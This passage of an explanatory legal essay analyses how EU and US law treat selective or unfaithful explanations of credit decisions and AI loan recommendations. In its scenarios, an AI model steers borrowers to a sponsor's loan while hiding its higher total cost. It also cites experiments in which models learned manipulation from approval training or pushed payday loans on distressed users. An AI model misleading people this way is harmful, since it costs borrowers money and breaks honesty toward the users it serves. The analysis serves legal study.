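Compared with people near the pass mark, the applicant is 15 points short on income and 25 on debt, so debt comes first. Compared with everyone, she is 30 points short on income and 20 on debt, so income comes first. With only two factors, an honest lender would probably mention both. But according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so with twenty factors the choice of comparison group could determine whether a factor is mentioned at all. The law rules out the worst selective explanations but still allows milder ones.

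The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, once applied these rules explicitly to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) held that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for refusing credit. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not pick reasons from a sample checklist if those reasons didn't accurately explain the refusal.

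The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that acting director Russell Vought said the bureau was reducing enforcement and would issue guidance only when necessary, but called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". Withdrawing guidance doesn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give the actual reasons, though they have less cause to expect the bureau to check.

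### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets each part of the ban. The guidelines aren't binding on courts, but national regulators are likely to follow them.

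**Technique.** The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Deceptive techniques include presenting false or misleading information. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, or drawing attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. "Loan B costs $101 less each month" arguably does this.

A system can fall under the ban because of its effect, even if nobody intended it to manipulate people. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative behaviour from their training data or from human feedback, as some models did in the experiments on training for approval. They make an exception for "incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. They also suggest a chatbot that occasionally invents facts may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users, added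 safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health.

**Impaired decision.** The technique must appreciably reduce a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. This is hard to apply to the borrower because only Loan B is within her monthly limit. An authority would have to show that she would probably have borrowed less, looked elsewhere or waited if she had known about the extra $1,470.

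Financial loss can count as **significant harm**, and the Commission gives the example of a chatbot offering fraudulent products. Relevant factors include severity, duration, the number of people affected and their vulnerability. If the site misled 10,000 borrowers in the same way, their combined extra cost would be $14.7 million. But under the guidelines, the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant", so a large total may not be enough if each borrower loses a modest amount over five years.

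Companies that violate the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission argues that the ban should be read narrowly because the penalties are so severe. It also treats ordinary advertising as lawful in itself, and distinguishes manipulation from persuasion that is open about its aims and gives people relevant, accurate information. Most selective explanations would not meet that description of persuasion, but they would not cause enough harm to be banned either.

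### Consumer and advertising law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses from misleading consumers in ways likely to change an average consumer's choices. It doesn't require significant harm, and an authority doesn't have to prove that anyone actually chose differently. A business can also break the directive by leaving out information that consumers need. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act cite a 2013 ruling, *Trento Sviluppo*, for the principle that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

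A selective explanation of Loan B fits this law much better than it fits Article 5(1)(a). In *Compass Banca*, a 2024 case that the guidelines also cite, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. This makes it easier to argue that a misleading focus on monthly payments breaks the law, even though the site could reply that an average consumer knows a longer loan usually costs more. A court would still have to consider the whole context.

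Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or operating interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A platform here means a service that publishes material its users supply, so a lender's own website or a private conversation with an assistant may not qualify. The article also does not apply to practices that the unfair-practices directive or the GDPR already covers.

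On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the Digital Fairness Act. The Act would be a regulation that applies directly in every member state and would add nearly twenty specific duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that it would blacklist certain dark patterns. The Act is not yet law, and Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* how well it would protect people dealing with AI agents. A blacklist written for buttons and menus might not cover an assistant that gives one-sided reasons in ordinary sentences.

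In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The agency treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't need to prove intent. Under its endorsement guides, people who recommend a product should disclose any connection to the seller that their audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight the audience gives the recommendation.

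In a 2020 FTC case closely resembling that of the loan site, the comparison website LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 over allegations that it sold positions in rankings it described as objective. The case involved rankings, not generated text, but an assistant that calls itself impartial while following a sponsor's instructions would be open to the same complaint.

### A lender that picks the convenient reason

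A lender that sells debt-management plans tells a refused applicant only that she has too much debt, although a higher income would also have changed the decision. If software alone made the decision, this explanation probably breaches the GDPR because it doesn't tell her that the lender used her income. In the United States, omitting income from the explanation is unlawful if it was a principal reason for the refusal.

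The explanation also promotes one of the lender's own products, so in the EU she could argue that it is a misleading commercial practice. That argument would be stronger if she bought a plan she didn't need. The AI Act's ban would be harder to use. The lender may have chosen the reason, in which case the AI system arguably didn't use a manipulative technique, and the cost of the plan may be too small to count as significant harm.

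If the concealed factor is gender, the refusal itself may be unlawful discrimination, and a better explanation won't make it lawful. An honest explanation would be useful mainly as evidence.

Enforcement is difficult because the letter looks normal. CK could see that her excellent score didn't match the refusal, but most applicants will have no such clue. A regulator would have to obtain the model and test it.

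### An assistant that praises a sponsor's product

The assistant on the loan site recommends Loan B because its instructions favour the lender, but mentions only the monthly payment. The borrower has no right to an explanation under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, since the choice is hers. From August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious, but it doesn't require them to reveal a commission.

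Consumer law covers undisclosed sponsorship. EU law treats hidden commercial intent as a misleading omission when it is likely to affect the consumer's decision, and US law would probably treat the commission as material if the site appeared impartial. A small "sponsored" label might fix the lack of disclosure, but it would not tell the reader about the $1,470 that the explanation leaves out. The site would still be at legal risk if its explanation gave the impression that Loan B was cheaper overall.

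In 2025, the CFPB withdrew a circular that had directly addressed this situation for American borrowers. It covered "preferencing and steering practices" by digital intermediaries for financial products. Federal law still bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance, but the circular was a clearer warning to comparison sites.

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act separately bans AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation and are likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission says that such a situation may be temporary, as with over-indebtedness, and gives the example of an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in financial distress. In Wu and colleagues' tests, most models promoted payday lenders to a user in serious financial trouble. A company that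 deployed an assistant like that in the EU could face a much stronger case than one whose assistant slanted its description of an ordinary loan.

The company that wrote the instructions may not be the only one responsible. The guidelines expect model providers to include proportionate safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts. Deployers must not bypass those safeguards. A developer whose model readily promotes harmful loans would therefore have difficulty placing all the blame on deployers.

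### An unfaithful explanation that nobody intended

Suppose the assistant recommends Loan B only because the borrower said it looked cheaper, but its explanation cites her $250 limit. Every statement in the explanation is true, and the site earns no commission. No general rule of EU or US law clearly entitles her to know that her remark determined the recommendation.

Lack of intent wouldn't by itself protect the site. EU unfair-practices law and the FTC's test for deception both depend on the likely effect on consumers, and Article 5(1)(a) can apply without intent. The difficulty would be showing that the misleading part of the explanation mattered. If the explanation had also given the total cost, she would have been wrong only about how the assistant reached its answer. She might have trusted it less if she had known, but she would still have had the facts she needed to choose.

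The same fault is far more serious in a refusal letter. If a lender uses a language model to explain a separate scoring model's decision, the explanation may sound right but name the wrong factors. The letter would then breach the EU requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" and the US duty to give "actual reasons". The lender's good faith doesn't make the reasons accurate. It would be safer to take the reasons from the scoring model and use the language model only to reword them.

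### Arguments over wider duties

The law could be extended to give people a right to an explanation of commercial recommendations as well as decisions. A borrower who follows bad advice may lose as much as an applicant who is wrongly refused, and she cannot see the operator's instructions. Supporters of this change can also cite the Vienna court's argument that a right to information means little if companies can supply false information that no one can check.

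One objection to requiring explanations is the cost. When the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, it cited the risk of much higher compliance costs, along with late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Requiring explanations also conflicts with protecting trade secrets, although under the arrangement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a company can disclose them to a regulator without giving them to competitors.

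In experiments, explanations often make people accept wrong answers more readily, so a duty to explain every recommendation could increase overreliance. The index-fund experiment suggests that disclosing a commercial interest isn't a reliable safeguard either. A law that measured success by the amount of information provided could therefore make little difference to people's choices or make them worse.

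It may also be impossible to comply fully, because nobody can yet guarantee that a language model's explanation of its own answer is faithful. The CJEU has ruled that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining a credit decision, which gives lenders a reason to avoid models they can't explain. Applying the same rule to every film suggestion would be excessive, because little depends on it.

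A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. The law could require a loan site to show the total cost and its own commission beside every recommendation, and to keep a record of the instructions it gave the assistant. An inspector could check all of these without knowing how the model reasoned. The July 2026 amendment already gives the EU's AI Office power to demand access to some AI systems and to order companies to keep relevant documents. The office can also fine a company for answering its requests with incomplete or misleading information. A similar rule for what companies tell customers would address selective explanations directly, although lawmakers would have to specify which facts companies must disclose for each kind of product.
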